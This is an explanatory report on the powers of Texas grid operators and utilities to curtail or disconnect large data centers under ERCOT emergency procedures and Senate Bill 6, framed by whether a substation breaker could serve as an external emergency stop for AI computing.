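# Grid operators' powers to disconnect large data centers, and whether they could serve as an AI emergency stop

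## Why do grid operators cut customers off, and who decides?

A grid operator runs a region's high-voltage network and keeps electricity supply equal to demand. When supply runs short and milder measures fail, the operator orders utilities to cut off some customers, because otherwise everyone may lose power. Engineers call this load shedding. Texas has extended the idea to data centers, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI systems, among other things. Since 2025, a state law called Senate Bill 6 has required new large customers on the high-voltage network to build their sites so that the utility can curtail them in such an emergency, which means reducing the power they draw, to zero if necessary.

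A switch outside a data center that can cut its power might also serve as an AI emergency stop, meaning a way for someone outside an AI system to reliably halt the computing it runs on. That depends on what the switch is for, who may order its use, and what happens inside the building when grid power goes out.

### Supply, demand and frequency

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants or batteries have to deliver electricity at the moment customers use it. Many power plants generate electricity with heavy spinning machines that turn in step with one another. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. If customers draw more energy than the plants supply, the difference comes from the machines' rotation, so the machines slow down and the frequency falls. If customers draw less, the frequency rises. Because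 the frequency is nearly the same across the whole grid, an operator can use that one number to tell whether supply matches demand across an entire state.

Small deviations in frequency happen all the time. A large drop is dangerous because protective equipment disconnects generators that run too slowly, to save them from damage. Each disconnection deepens the power shortage and lowers the frequency further, so more generators disconnect. A shortage of a few percent can black out the whole system this way.

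Suppose customers want 80,000 megawatts (MW) but the plants can make only 76,000. The operator has no practical way to give everyone 95 percent of what they want. Utilities can save some power by slightly lowering the voltage on local lines, but they have to cover the rest of the shortfall by cutting some customers off completely for a while. Cutting off 4,000 MW of demand keeps the other 76,000 MW supplied. The *Nodal Operating Guides* (ERCOT, 2026), the Texas grid operator's emergency rulebook, require ERCOT to be able to shed enough load manually to stop the fall in frequency and keep generators from tripping.

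### Who gives orders to whom in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid and the wholesale electricity market for most of the state. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) regulates utilities, oversees ERCOT and approves its rules. In June 2026, the commission approved ERCOT's rules for handling large customers' requests to connect to the grid, Utility Dive reported. The utilities, meaning here the companies, cooperatives and city-owned bodies that own the wires, rank below ERCOT and above the customers.

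The commission writes and approves rules in advance, but ERCOT's control room operators make the decisions during an emergency. ERCOT's guides give them the authority to make and carry out those decisions, and the emergency procedure does not require them to ask the commission first. They send orders to transmission operators, which are the utilities or their agents in charge of the high-voltage lines, and to qualified scheduling entities, which deal with ERCOT on behalf of power plants and of customers who sell reductions in their demand. A transmission operator must ensure that a load-shed order takes effect, and the local distribution companies under it must obey its reasonable instructions.

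In an ordinary load-shed order, ERCOT gives each utility an amount of power to cut, in megawatts, in proportion to that utility's share of past peak demand, according to ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026). The utility decides which customers lose power, and ERCOT has no oversight of the utility's outage plan. ERCOT does not normally operate customers' equipment. Utilities must try to keep circuits that serve designated critical loads out of the plan. The guides that rank which critical loads should get power back first list military sites, law enforcement, public health and communication facilities, and whatever the grid itself needs to recover, but they do not list data centers by name.

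The authority also has physical limits. If an instruction conflicts with a restriction that a utility has placed on equipment to protect it, ERCOT (2025) tells its operators to honor the restriction.

ERCOT has adopted a rule, not yet in effect as of the August 2026 edition of its guides, that would bring it closer to ordering the disconnection of a particular building. The rule creates a class of customers called voluntary early curtailment loads, who agree to reduce their demand before an emergency begins. If one of them fails to comply, ERCOT may instruct the transmission operator to disconnect that customer remotely. If the customer shares its site with a power plant or battery in ERCOT's market, the instruction may go to its scheduling entity instead. In either case, ERCOT does not open the switch itself. The rule takes effect only once ERCOT has changed its computer systems.

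### The steps of a shortage

ERCOT tracks a shortage mainly through a measure of its reserves called physical responsive capability, which is roughly the capacity already connected that can respond quickly when frequency changes. As this figure falls, ERCOT first calls up reserves it has bought in advance, including Non-Spin, which comes largely from plants that can start or raise their output at short notice. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2004* (2025) set the trigger for Non-Spin at 3,200 MW in December 2025, and ERCOT revised it the following February.

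Paid reductions in demand come next. If reserves drop below 3,000 MW after ERCOT has used Non-Spin, and it does not expect them to recover within 30 minutes, it may call on its Emergency Response Service. This is a pool of customers under contract to cut their demand within either ten or thirty minutes. ERCOT may also ask the public to save electricity. Its checklist for shift supervisors, in the version effective September 1, 2026, also includes a request to large loads under a curtailment program (ERCOT, 2026).

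All of this can happen before ERCOT declares an energy emergency alert (EEA). The alert has three levels, with these triggers in the guides and the September checklist:

| Level | Reserves | Frequency | Main actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | Below 2,500 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | No separate trigger | Start all available generators, import power, use any remaining Emergency Response Service |
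| EEA 2 | Below 2,000 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | ERCOT may declare it after 15 minutes below 59.91 Hz | Cut industrial customers who sell reserves, lower local voltage, appeal to the public |
| EEA 3 | ERCOT cannot keep them above 1,500 MW | ERCOT may declare it after 20 minutes below 59.91 Hz or at any reading below 59.8 Hz; it must after 25 minutes below 59.91 Hz, or at once below 59.5 Hz | Firm load shed |

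ERCOT does not have to declare the levels in order. If several large power plants suddenly went offline, the frequency could fall below 59.5 Hz within moments, and ERCOT would then go directly to Level 3.

ERCOT's overview gives planning estimates of how much each step can contribute, though the real amounts depend on the day. At Level 1, neighboring grids can send up to 1,220 MW, and power plants able to switch between grids can supply up to 2,184 MW. At Level 2, the industrial customers can provide up to 1,000 MW, the utilities' own load management programs 70 to 300 MW, and lowering voltage another 1,200 to 1,300 MW.

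The September checklist also has a new step for large customers that share a site and a metering arrangement with a power plant and have curtailment duties imposed by the PUCT. Before an alert, ERCOT warns these customers that it may need them to act. At Level 2 it instructs them, through their scheduling entities, to use less electricity or switch to their backup generators, so that the plant's output can go to the grid. Because either response frees up that output, a data center that switches to its own generators can comply in full and keep computing.

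Firm load shed is compulsory and falls on customers who have not agreed to any interruption. ERCOT orders it in blocks of 100 MW. By ERCOT's rule of thumb, one megawatt serves about 250 homes at peak hours, so each block equals the demand of about 25,000 homes. Utilities must shed the load without delay, taking at most 30 minutes for load they can switch remotely (through a system called SCADA) and at most an hour for the rest. If the frequency keeps falling in the meantime, relays automatically cut more load.

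Customers can be reconnected only when ERCOT authorizes it. The checklist calls for restoring all firm load before reconnecting the industrial customers who sold their reserves. The alert ends when reserves are adequate again. Every stage of the procedure depends on electrical conditions, measured in megawatts and hertz, regardless of what customers use their electricity for.

### February 2021

ERCOT has ordered firm load shed four times: 500 MW in December 1989, 1,000 MW in April 2006, 4,000 MW in February 2011 and 20,000 MW in February 2021.

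That week, Winter Storm Uri froze much of the equipment that Texas power plants depend on. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by staff of the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids (NERC), found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service in ERCOT for more than two consecutive days, nearly half of the grid's highest winter demand up to then, 69,871 MW. The loss peaked at 52,277 MW, or 48.6 percent of generation, according to ERCOT slides for the state legislature that Des (2021) reposted.

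ERCOT ordered the first outages in the early hours of February 15, 2021. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) records that shedding continued for nearly three consecutive days and reached 20,000 MW at its peak. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* says the order was meant to prevent the grid from collapsing, and calls it the largest manually controlled load shed in US history. The outages that week affected more than 4.5 million people. The grid as a whole stayed up, which is evidence that load shedding works, but the shedding left people without heat in freezing weather.

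The cuts also did some damage to the supply they were meant to protect. Many Texas power plants burn natural gas, and some of the facilities that produce and process the gas run on electricity from the grid. ERCOT had not expected its blackouts to hit those facilities, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary of the federal report by MMUA, a Minnesota association of city-owned utilities. The amount of gas lost this way is unknown because many of the facilities had never been identified as critical. A utility that has to cut thousands of megawatts in half an hour will cut what it can reach, and it may not know what the power is used for.

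Cobler (2026), in a *Texas Tribune* article on the state's record demand, connects the 2021 blackouts with the laws that followed, including the one on disconnecting data centers. When a utility has to cut a fixed number of megawatts, each megawatt it cuts from a data center is one fewer to cut from homes. By ERCOT's figure of 250 homes per megawatt, disconnecting a single site of 75 MW, the usual Texas threshold for a "large load", would spare nearly 19,000 homes.

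### How large the demand has become

Texas set a new record for electricity demand on July 22, 2026. ERCOT's monthly overview (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 91,134 MW for the hour ending at 6 p.m., and *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026), from EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, gives 91.1 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). Some press accounts, including Xataka's *Las baterías están empezando a revolucionar las redes eléctricas de muchos países* (2026), give 91,308 MW, about 0.2 percent more. ERCOT's figure is an hourly value, and demand may well have been higher at some moment within the hour, which could explain the difference. The previous record was 85,508 MW, set in August 2023.

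The grid met the new peak without an emergency, and neither of the two notices that ERCOT issued in July concerned a shortage of reserves. Xataka credits the state's batteries, whose capacity grew from 857 MW in 2021 to about 21,700 MW in July 2026. High demand does not by itself cause load shedding, and in 2021 the problem was a collapse in supply.

Large loads, which include data centers and other large sites, are still a modest part of that demand. By July ERCOT had approved 9,456 MW of them to draw power. The individual sites' peaks that month added up to 4,370 MW, less than 5 percent of the record peak. But that is more than the roughly 2,500 MW of reserves at which ERCOT enters an emergency, so whether these sites cut their use in a shortage can decide whether other customers lose power.

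The queue of sites waiting to connect is much larger. Henry's *Large Load Update*, an article from the regional reliability body Texas RE, reported that the demand under study grew from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the eleven months to October 2025, and that 80 of the projects each expected to draw more than 1 GW. One such site equals ten of ERCOT's load-shed blocks. By August 2026, according to the National Law Review, the queue reportedly held more than 1,800 projects totaling over 474 GW, about 90 percent of them data centers. That total is five times Texas's record peak demand.

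Most of the proposed load will probably never be built. Of the 445.8 GW that ERCOT (2026) counted in its April report, 321 GW came from applicants who had not yet submitted any studies. In June, Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the PUCT, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In September, ERCOT sorted the projects for Batch Zero, its first group study of large loads. It conditionally placed 66.4 GW in the top tier and 127.9 GW in a second, and left out 302.2 GW. But the top tier alone, if all of it were built and running at once, would equal nearly three quarters of ERCOT's record peak demand.

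On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed the PUCT and ERCOT to audit the data centers in the connection queue. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more to draw power. The governor's order shows that political leaders can quickly hold up data centers' grid connections, but it did not cut off any site already running. As of November 28, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause. Its audit reports are due on December 10, and the PUCT commissioners are scheduled to discuss them on December 17.

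## What does Texas Senate Bill 6 require of new large loads?

Most of Senate Bill 6 concerns who pays to connect large electricity customers in Texas and how the state plans for them. For example, before a company connects a site above the law's size threshold, it must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the land and commit money toward the transmission lines it will need. Two passages concern emergencies. The curtailment clause, §39.170(a) of the Utilities Code, requires utilities to prepare to curtail certain new customers during firm load shed. The backup clause, §37.0561(e), lets ERCOT require large sites with enough backup generation to either run it or curtail, after ERCOT has used the reductions and reserves it pays for.

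According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), a summary by Senate staff, one of the bill's four objectives was to protect residential customers from outages "by requiring large loads to share the load shed obligation." ERCOT was then estimating 130 to 150 GW of additional demand by 2030.

Senators King and Schwertner filed the bill in February 2025. The Senate passed it 31 to 0 in March, the House passed an amended version 103 to 25 on May 27, and the Senate accepted the House's amendments two days later, again 31 to 0. These votes met the two-thirds majority that Texas requires for a law to take effect immediately instead of on September 1. The lawyer Moore (2025) wrote in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* that, as of June 5, the governor had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and that it would take effect by June 23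 unless he vetoed it. It became law that month, but the curtailment clause has a later starting date.

### The curtailment clause

The bill's enrolled text, the final version that the Texas Legislature sent to the governor, includes a curtailment clause. Under this clause, the PUCT must require ERCOT to ensure that each utility serving a "transmission-voltage customer" develops a protocol for curtailing that customer's load during firm load shed. The protocol must include "the installation of any necessary equipment or technology before the customer is interconnected."

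These duties all apply to the data center's owner indirectly, as conditions the utility sets for connecting the site. Because the equipment must be installed before the site is connected, the utility can refuse to connect a site that lacks it. This is much easier than getting an owner to add switchgear to a building already in use.

The clause covers every kind of utility in the ERCOT region. Most of the clause's chapter does not apply to electric cooperatives or city-owned utilities, so the legislature amended §39.002 to include them. Without that change, a developer could have avoided the requirement by building in a cooperative's territory.

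The utility must also confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" so that they shed load in a coordinated way. This gives the site's staff a chance to reduce demand in steps, but the clause does not require the customer's consent to curtailment. A utility with only minutes to act could reasonably conclude that conferring was not feasible.

The clause exempts load operated by a "critical load industrial customer", Texas's term for industrial sites where losing power would endanger people on the premises. It also exempts natural gas facilities that the state has designated as critical. Utilities unknowingly blacked out facilities of this kind in February 2021. Neither exemption mentions data centers, so an ordinary data center would not qualify.

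The clause applies only to load interconnected after December 31, 2025. This excludes every data center already running by then, which is more sites than the exemptions exclude.

ERCOT and the utilities already had the power to disconnect sites, so they can still cut off a site that the clause does not cover. Senate Bill 6 adds preparation at particular sites, so that when ERCOT orders firm load shed, the utility has a plan for the new data center and any equipment the plan needs. The clause does not set a response time or a number of megawatts, require testing of the arrangement, or include its own penalty.

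### No minimum size

The curtailment requirement in §39.170(a) depends on how a customer connects to the grid. The enrolled text sets no 75 MW minimum for it, although summaries of the law often give one. A 40 MW factory and a 400 MW data center are both covered if they connect directly to the high-voltage network. The 75 MW figure appears in two other places. Section 37.0561(c) sets it as the threshold for the connection standards, and allows the PUCT to choose a lower number but not a higher one. Section 39.170(b) uses it to define who can sell demand reductions through the Large Load Demand Management Service (LLDMS), a voluntary paid program.

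The equipment requirement has no size condition, but the statute's heading and several summaries could lead readers to think it covers only large loads. The heading of §39.170 is "Large Load Demand Management Service", which suggests that everything beneath it is about large loads. The Senate Research Center says the bill requires "large load customers served at transmission level" to install the equipment, which adds a size condition and moves the duty from the utility to the customer. Slides by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) use the heading "Curtailment Capability for Transmission-Voltage Loads", which matches the statute, but then describe the requirement as applying to large loads. Moore introduces the whole act as a set of requirements for projects over 75 MW.

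The bill's first draft probably explains much of this. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, as introduced, limited the clause to a "transmission-voltage large load customer" subject to the §37.0561 standards, so the 75 MW threshold did apply. On March 13, 2025, the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce voted 10 to 0 to replace that version. Its substitute, *S.B. No. 6* (2025), removed the words "large load" and the reference to §37.0561, and every later version kept that change.

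The committee removed a size limit from this provision but kept one in the next subsection, which is good evidence that the broader wording was deliberate. One could still argue for the narrower reading because the sponsors' statement of intent is entirely about large loads. The choice between readings matters mainly for sites of a few tens of megawatts, because much smaller customers seldom need a direct connection to the high-voltage network. The act does not define "transmission-voltage customer", which leaves some room for argument about sites served through unusual arrangements.

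### From "remotely disconnected" to "curtailed"

Senate Bill 6 is also commonly misread as requiring a remote switch at each new data center. The introduced bill required "equipment that allows the load to be remotely disconnected during firm load shed," but the March substitute removed the phrase, and the enrolled text does not contain the word "remote" or "disconnect."

The replacement wording is looser in two ways. First, a site can curtail without disconnecting, for example by reducing its load from 300 MW to 100 MW. Second, the wording doesn't specify how the load is reduced. A utility could comply with a breaker that its control room can open remotely. It could perhaps also comply with a written procedure for phoning the site and having staff there turn equipment down, if it could show that no further equipment was "necessary".

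Utilities still have reasons to want the remote switch, since ERCOT's deadlines for shedding load are short and it is awkward to use the telephone to shed a data center that draws as much power as a small city. But those deadlines allow extra time for load that a utility cannot switch remotely, so firm load shed does not imply a remote switch. Some or all new Texas data centers may well have one, but it would be because of a utility's own standards or a site's contract, since the statute does not guarantee it.

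The legislature also removed this clause's wording on who installs the equipment. Under the March substitute and the version that a House committee later approved, the utility "installs, or requires to be installed" the equipment, so a utility could clearly pass the job to the customer. The enrolled text makes installation part of the protocol without naming an installer. A separate section requires the PUCT to make customers above the 75 MW threshold contribute to the utility's costs of connecting them, but the act does not single out curtailment equipment.

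The enrolled text also does not mention data centers or artificial intelligence. It treats a data center, a steel mill and a hydrogen plant alike, as quantities of electricity demand. The curtailment clause requires preparation only for firm load shed.

### The backup clause

Section 37.0561(e) applies sooner and covers a narrower group: customers above the 75 MW threshold that have "on-site backup generating facilities". The act defines these as generators that cannot export energy to the transmission grid and that together can serve at least half of the site's demand.

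The clause works in three stages. First, the customer tells its utility about its backup generation, and the utility passes the information to ERCOT. Second, ERCOT sets the point, before or during an energy emergency alert, at which it can give these customers reasonable notice that an instruction may follow. Third, after ERCOT has used "all available market services, except for frequency responsive services," it may direct the utility to require the customer to run its backup generators or cut its power use. The exception lets ERCOT keep the reserves that respond automatically when frequency drops, in case another power plant fails.

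ERCOT can therefore use the backup clause before ordinary customers lose power, whereas the curtailment clause applies once utilities are already cutting customers off. The clauses also differ in what counts as compliance, since a data center can satisfy the backup clause by starting its generators, as long as its demand on the grid falls. Whether its computers keep running during the switch depends on equipment inside the building. The enrolled text does not expressly state who chooses between generating and curtailing, but the natural reading is that the customer does, since the instruction is to do one or the other.

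A 300 MW data center with 150 MW of generators that cannot export power meets the definition, and running them at full output would cut its demand on the grid by 150 MW. With 149 MW of generators, it would fall outside the definition. So would a site whose generators could supply all 300 MW but could also export to the transmission grid, because the definition excludes exporting equipment. Owners would therefore have some room to design sites that avoid the clause, though ERCOT could still cut power to those sites through firm load shed.

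The clause does not authorize or require anyone to break an emissions limit or other environmental rule. If a site's air permit does not allow its diesel generators to run, the owner cannot use ERCOT's instruction as an excuse to run them and has to curtail. The clause also does not stop customers from selling reductions through the LLDMS.

ERCOT must count each use of the backup clause as firm load shed when it adjusts market prices. The adjustment keeps prices at a level that reflects the shortage. Without it, an ordered cut in demand would lower prices as if power had become plentiful.

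The clause became milder and more detailed as the bill advanced. The introduced version allowed ERCOT to have large customers run their backup generators during an alert. It didn't let customers curtail instead or define how much generation counted. The March substitute added the option to curtail and the 50 percent test. The House committee added the condition that ERCOT must use up its market services first, and also allowed the notice threshold to come before an alert.

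### The fast track that the House dropped

The House committee's version contained a larger addition, §37.0562, that was left out of the final law. It would have moved some projects ahead of others in the connection queue. A company could have qualified by starting up, within 180 days of connecting, enough generation on its own side of the meter to supply its full demand. For a site above 75 MW, it could instead have made a binding commitment to ERCOT to operate as a "flexible load" for at least ten years.

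This version defined a flexible load as one whose operator was contractually required to reduce its demand, or supply it entirely from backup generation, when ERCOT directed it or the grid's integrity required it. When studying such a site, utilities could have assumed that it would not always need grid power, which might have reduced the new transmission it needed. If a site that had used the fast track switched to its own generation during an alert, the drop in its grid demand would have counted toward its utility's share of load shedding. The PUCT would have set financial penalties for operators who failed to respond.

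The fast track would have required some new data centers in Texas to follow ERCOT's instructions for a decade in return for a faster connection. The enrolled bill does not include it. Because the Senate accepted the House's amendments unchanged, the House must have removed the fast track before its final vote on May 27. Even if it had survived, data center operators could have met their obligation by switching to backup generators, which would have relieved the grid without necessarily shutting down any computers.

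### How far the rules have got

The curtailment clause is addressed to the PUCT, so what it requires of large loads in practice depends on the rules and contracts that implement it. If a rule specified a type of breaker, a communication link or a response time, large loads would have a known physical capability and not just a general duty to prepare.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas's proposed rule, 16 Texas Administrative Code §25.521(a), repeats the statute and adds no technical standard for the equipment. It is unclear whether the commission has since adopted the rule. Adopting it as proposed would change little, since ERCOT and the utilities would still have to decide what equipment is necessary. The commission treats the paid service in §39.170(b) separately. According to commission slides, its staff were asking in October 2025 which policy decisions on that service the commission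 should make and which it should leave to ERCOT's stakeholder process.

The rule that has advanced furthest is §25.194, which sets the connection standards that §37.0561 calls for. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, by the lawyer Boldt (2026), reports that the commission voted on March 12, 2026, to publish a draft for "new loads of 75 MW or greater". It describes the draft's main burdens as financial obligations and disclosure requirements. The commission adopted a softer version on September 18, 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission eliminated a non-refundable connection fee and gave developers more time to meet the milestones for drawing power.

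Those changes concern money and schedules. Section 37.0561, which the rule implements, requires the commission to write standards on matters such as fees, site control, financial security and backup generation, but gives no instruction on disconnection equipment. The statute also calls for standards that maintain reliability, so the commission could have required such equipment on its own initiative. No such requirement has been confirmed in the adopted rule.

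A standard contract may matter more than either rule. On November 5, 2026, PUCT staff asked for comments on a draft Standard Large Load Interconnection Agreement (Project No. 59999), which would become the usual contract for connecting data centers and other large sites in the ERCOT region. The contract would have two parties if the company that sells a site its electric service also owns the transmission lines, and three if it doesn't. Comments are due on December 14, 2026, so the terms can still change.

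The draft contract requires the customer to pay the full cost of the facilities that connect its load, and certain other costs, and sets out what each party must do at each stage of the connection, according to the National Law Review. It also calls for the disclosures required by §25.194, including data on water and energy use. It gives ERCOT and PUCT staff audit and verification powers, and lets ERCOT reallocate a customer's transmission capacity in specified circumstances. Staff have asked whether the contract should forbid a customer from assigning it to another company, which could affect who is responsible for a site after it is sold.

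The draft contract terms that the National Law Review lists do not include disconnection equipment. A short summary can leave out a technical clause, so this is weak evidence that the draft has none. But the contract is an obvious place for one, because it binds the utility and the site owner directly and they sign it before the site connects, which is also the statute's deadline for having the equipment in place. Anyone who wants remotely operated breakers to be standard at Texas data centers could propose the wording by December 14.

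A further rule, *16 TAC §25.205*, published in the Texas Register, governs the conditions that the PUCT can attach when a data center shares a site with an existing power plant.

### Four data centers compared

Suppose a company has two data centers, one that draws 60 MW and one that draws 300 MW. Both connect directly to the high-voltage network, neither qualifies for an exemption, and each has non-exporting backup generators for at least half its demand. Their duties under the two clauses depend on the year in which they connect:

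| Data center | Curtailment clause, §39.170(a) | Backup clause, §37.0561(e) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MW, connected in 2025 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 60 MW, connected in 2026 | Applies | Does not apply |
| 300 MW, connected in 2025 | Does not apply | Probably does not apply, unless the site expands |
| 300 MW, connected in 2026 | Applies | Depends on how §25.194 treats sites connected before its adoption |

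Only the utility serving the 60 MW site from 2026 must have a protocol for curtailing it, even though the 300 MW site from 2025 draws five times as much power. ERCOT and the utilities can still cut power to either site during firm load shed, but for the older site, the utility has to use whatever switches and procedures it already had.

The backup clause is harder to apply to the 300 MW sites. Section 37.0561(c) limits the standards to customers "requesting a new or expanded interconnection". A site that connected in 2025 requested and received its connection before any standards existed, so they most likely don't apply to it. The 2026 site's status is less certain, because the PUCT adopted §25.194 only on September 18, 2026.

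Whether §25.194 applies to sites already connected matters more because ERCOT paused approvals of data centers of 75 MW or more on August 3. Any 300 MW data center that ERCOT approved in 2026 was probably approved before the pause, and therefore before §25.194 existed. If the rule applies only to later requests, the backup clause may not yet cover any large data center that connected in 2026. If the rule also applies to sites already connected, the clause could cover all of those with enough generation. The pause does not affect the 60 MW site, which is below its threshold.

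Expanding a site can change these answers. If the 60 MW data center asks to add 20 MW, its 80 MW total exceeds the threshold, so the §37.0561 standards apply to its request. Any expansion of the 300 MW site from 2025 would also bring it under those standards. The effect under the curtailment clause is less clear, because the clause covers "a load interconnected after December 31, 2025" without specifying whether an expansion brings in the whole site or only the added megawatts. If only the added megawatts count, an owner who added 50 MW to the 300 MW site would need a curtailment protocol for just those 50 MW.

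## How is a data center disconnected at the substation?

A large data center takes its power from the high-voltage network at a substation, and the utility can cut it off by opening circuit breakers there. A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the full current of a line. A utility operator can open it from a control room, or an automatic relay can open it when the grid's frequency falls too far. ERCOT can also have a customer lower its own demand, which leaves the site connected.

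### From ERCOT's control room to the breaker

When ERCOT runs short of reserves and needs utilities to shed firm load, an operator in its control room calls the transmission operators on a telephone hotline. According to ERCOT, the control room has separate desks for tasks such as transmission security and dealing with power plants, and a shift supervisor oversees them all. The control room's manual, *Transmission and Security Desk Operating Procedure* (2026), covers "three-part communication" for such calls, in which ERCOT's operator gives the instruction, the utility's operator repeats it back, and ERCOT's operator confirms it.

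Hartmann and Badri (2026), in *New Market Facing Functionalities*, warn that the number of calls in an emergency can overwhelm operators. ERCOT still gives load-shed orders by telephone, but it has built a messaging tool to replace many of the calls. Its operators will be able to send a prepared load-shed message to all the utilities at once, which will sound an alarm at each utility until someone acknowledges it. ERCOT plans to test the tool alongside the hotline in early 2027 and bring it into regular use in the second quarter, if the necessary rule change is approved.

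To cut off a data center, the utility's operator selects its breakers on a screen and sends a command through SCADA, the utility's remote control system. The command travels over a communications network to a controller in the substation, which sends current through an electromagnet called a trip coil. The coil releases a latch, and a spring or similar mechanism drives the breaker's contacts apart. An electric arc carries the current across the gap until it dies out as the alternating current passes through zero, and the line stops supplying the site. The substation sends back the breaker's position and the current on the line, so the operator can check that the command worked.

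| Step | Usual owner of the equipment | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT gives the order | ERCOT and the utility, each at its own end | A few minutes |
| The utility chooses what to cut | Utility | Minutes, if it has a plan |
| SCADA carries the command | Utility | Seconds |
| The breaker opens | Utility | Less than a tenth of a second |
| The site loses grid supply | Customer, beyond the connection point | Immediate |

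These are rough engineering figures. ERCOT's rules set only a 30-minute limit for disconnecting load that a utility can switch remotely. Nearly all the delay comes from people talking and making decisions, so a utility that already knew which site to disconnect could do it within about a minute.

A customer that takes high-voltage service usually owns the breakers on its side and the transformers that lower the voltage. The utility usually owns the line and the breakers at the other end, so it can disconnect the site without entering the property or getting help from the customer's staff.

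Breakers are also very reliable, because utilities depend on them to stop short circuits. ERCOT's *Disturbance Monitoring and System Protection* (2026) requires each breaker to have two trip coils, each able to open it alone. The coils run on batteries in the substation, so they work even when the surrounding grid has lost power. If a breaker sticks, the operator can open the next ones along the network, although this may cut off other customers. A crew can also go to the substation and trip the breaker by hand.

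There is less evidence about how smoothly utilities would cut off a data center in particular. In February 2021 they mostly switched ordinary circuits. ERCOT's *2026 Summer Load Shed Training Exercise* (2026) announces a three-hour online tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an emergency without switching anything off.

ERCOT can also order firm load shed for a local problem. Its *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) authorizes its operators to do this when part of the network exceeds its operating limits, for example when a line carries more power than it safely can. Cutting load on the other side of the state wouldn't help, so such an order is more likely than a statewide one to fall on one particular data center.

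### Sites with more than one feed

Many large data centers have two or more lines from the grid, so that they keep running if one fails. Opening the breakers on one line may not affect the computers, because another line takes over the load. To isolate the site, the utility has to open the breakers on every line into it, preferably at nearly the same time so that the last line doesn't overload.

The number of breakers an operator has to open depends on the substation's layout. In a common layout called a ring bus, the breakers form a loop and each line joins the loop between two of them. If the operator opens only one of the two, power still reaches the line from the other side. Disconnecting a data center with two lines, each from a different ring-bus substation, therefore means opening four breakers. An operator in a hurry could miss one, so a utility would want to write down the switching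 sequence beforehand.

Some data centers share a line with other customers. If a data center connects partway along the line and has no dedicated utility breaker, opening the breakers at the ends of the line cuts off everyone on it. The utility might therefore hesitate to open them, or might need the data center to open its own breaker. A dedicated utility breaker at the connection point solves this, and a utility could call it "necessary" under Senate Bill 6.

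### What utilities require before they connect a site

Texas utilities set much of the technical detail of how data centers connect to their lines. NERC's standard FAC-001 requires each owner of transmission lines to document its technical requirements for customers that connect to them. Oncor serves the Dallas area, CenterPoint serves Houston, AEP Texas serves much of the south and west of the state, and Austin and San Antonio own their utilities. Because each utility has its own requirements, similar data centers in different cities may have different switchgear.

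To disconnect a data center in an emergency, the most important requirement is that the utility's control room can open every breaker that feeds the site. The utility also needs live readings of the site's demand (telemetry) to know how many megawatts it would gain by cutting the site off. The site must also appear in the utility's load-shed plan. A utility might leave out a data center that it can easily switch off, for example because it has always cut power to neighborhood circuits instead. Transmission companies must file their procedures for interrupting load with ERCOT, but a general procedure need not name individual customers.

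The Public Utility Commission of Texas seems to expect remote switching. Its slides on Senate Bill 6 list "remote curtailment equipment for transmission-voltage loads" among the law's tools, although the enacted clause leaves out the word "remote".

ERCOT can require utilities to install recorders at sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more. The recorders log voltage, current and whether the breakers are open or closed. The utility has up to 18 months after ERCOT's request to install them, but it can object that installation is infeasible. The recorders would show afterwards exactly when a data center lost its supply, but they can't disconnect it.

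### Relays that act when frequency falls

When the grid's frequency is collapsing, there is no time to order a disconnection by telephone. Utilities therefore fit some circuits with under-frequency relays, which measure the frequency locally and trip a breaker when it falls below a set level. The relays work without an order from ERCOT or a communications link.

ERCOT's *System Operations and Control Requirements* (2026) requires utilities to have such relays on at least 25 percent of the system's load. The relays act in five stages, so that the grid sheds only as much as it needs to. The August 2026 edition contains the stages then in force and a replacement set, which takes effect once ERCOT has implemented it, and no earlier than October 1, 2026:

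| Frequency | Total share of load shed, August 2026 rule | Total share of load shed, replacement rule |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3 Hz | At least 5% | At least 5% |
| 59.1 Hz | At least 5% | At least 10% |
| 58.9 Hz | At least 15% | At least 15% |
| 58.7 Hz | At least 15% | At least 20% |
| 58.5 Hz | At least 25% | At least 25% |

The percentages are running totals. If customers are drawing 80,000 MW, the relays cut at least 4,000 MW at 59.3 Hz and at least 20,000 MW by 58.5 Hz. Utilities cut 20,000 MW by hand at the worst point in February 2021. Both versions let a relay wait at most 30 cycles, or half a second, before it trips. The relay and the breaker then have another 10 cycles to disconnect the circuit, so it loses power within about two-thirds of a second. The replacement rule also sets a minimum wait of six cycles, which makes a relay less likely to react to a brief disturbance.

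A slower set of relays acts when the frequency stays at or below 59.5 Hz. These relays cut at least 1.5 percent of load after 90 seconds, 3 percent after 120 seconds and 4.5 percent after 150 seconds. Utilities can choose whether to use them under the August rule, but must use them under its replacement.

These relays are the fastest way to cut load, but they will often miss a large data center. ERCOT notes that they are generally on equipment that operates below 60 kilovolts, whereas transmission-voltage customers connect above that level. The rules do allow data centers to take part, because ERCOT excuses large computing sites from staying connected through a dip in frequency if they are tripping under their utility's relay program. But a utility is not supposed to meet its whole obligation in one stage, and a 300 MW campus is large for a program that cuts load in small steps.

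The load that a utility must equip with relays is a percentage of all the load it serves, including transmission-voltage customers. A new 300 MW data center therefore adds 75 MW to the requirement. If the data center has no relay of its own, the utility must find all 75 MW on other customers' circuits.

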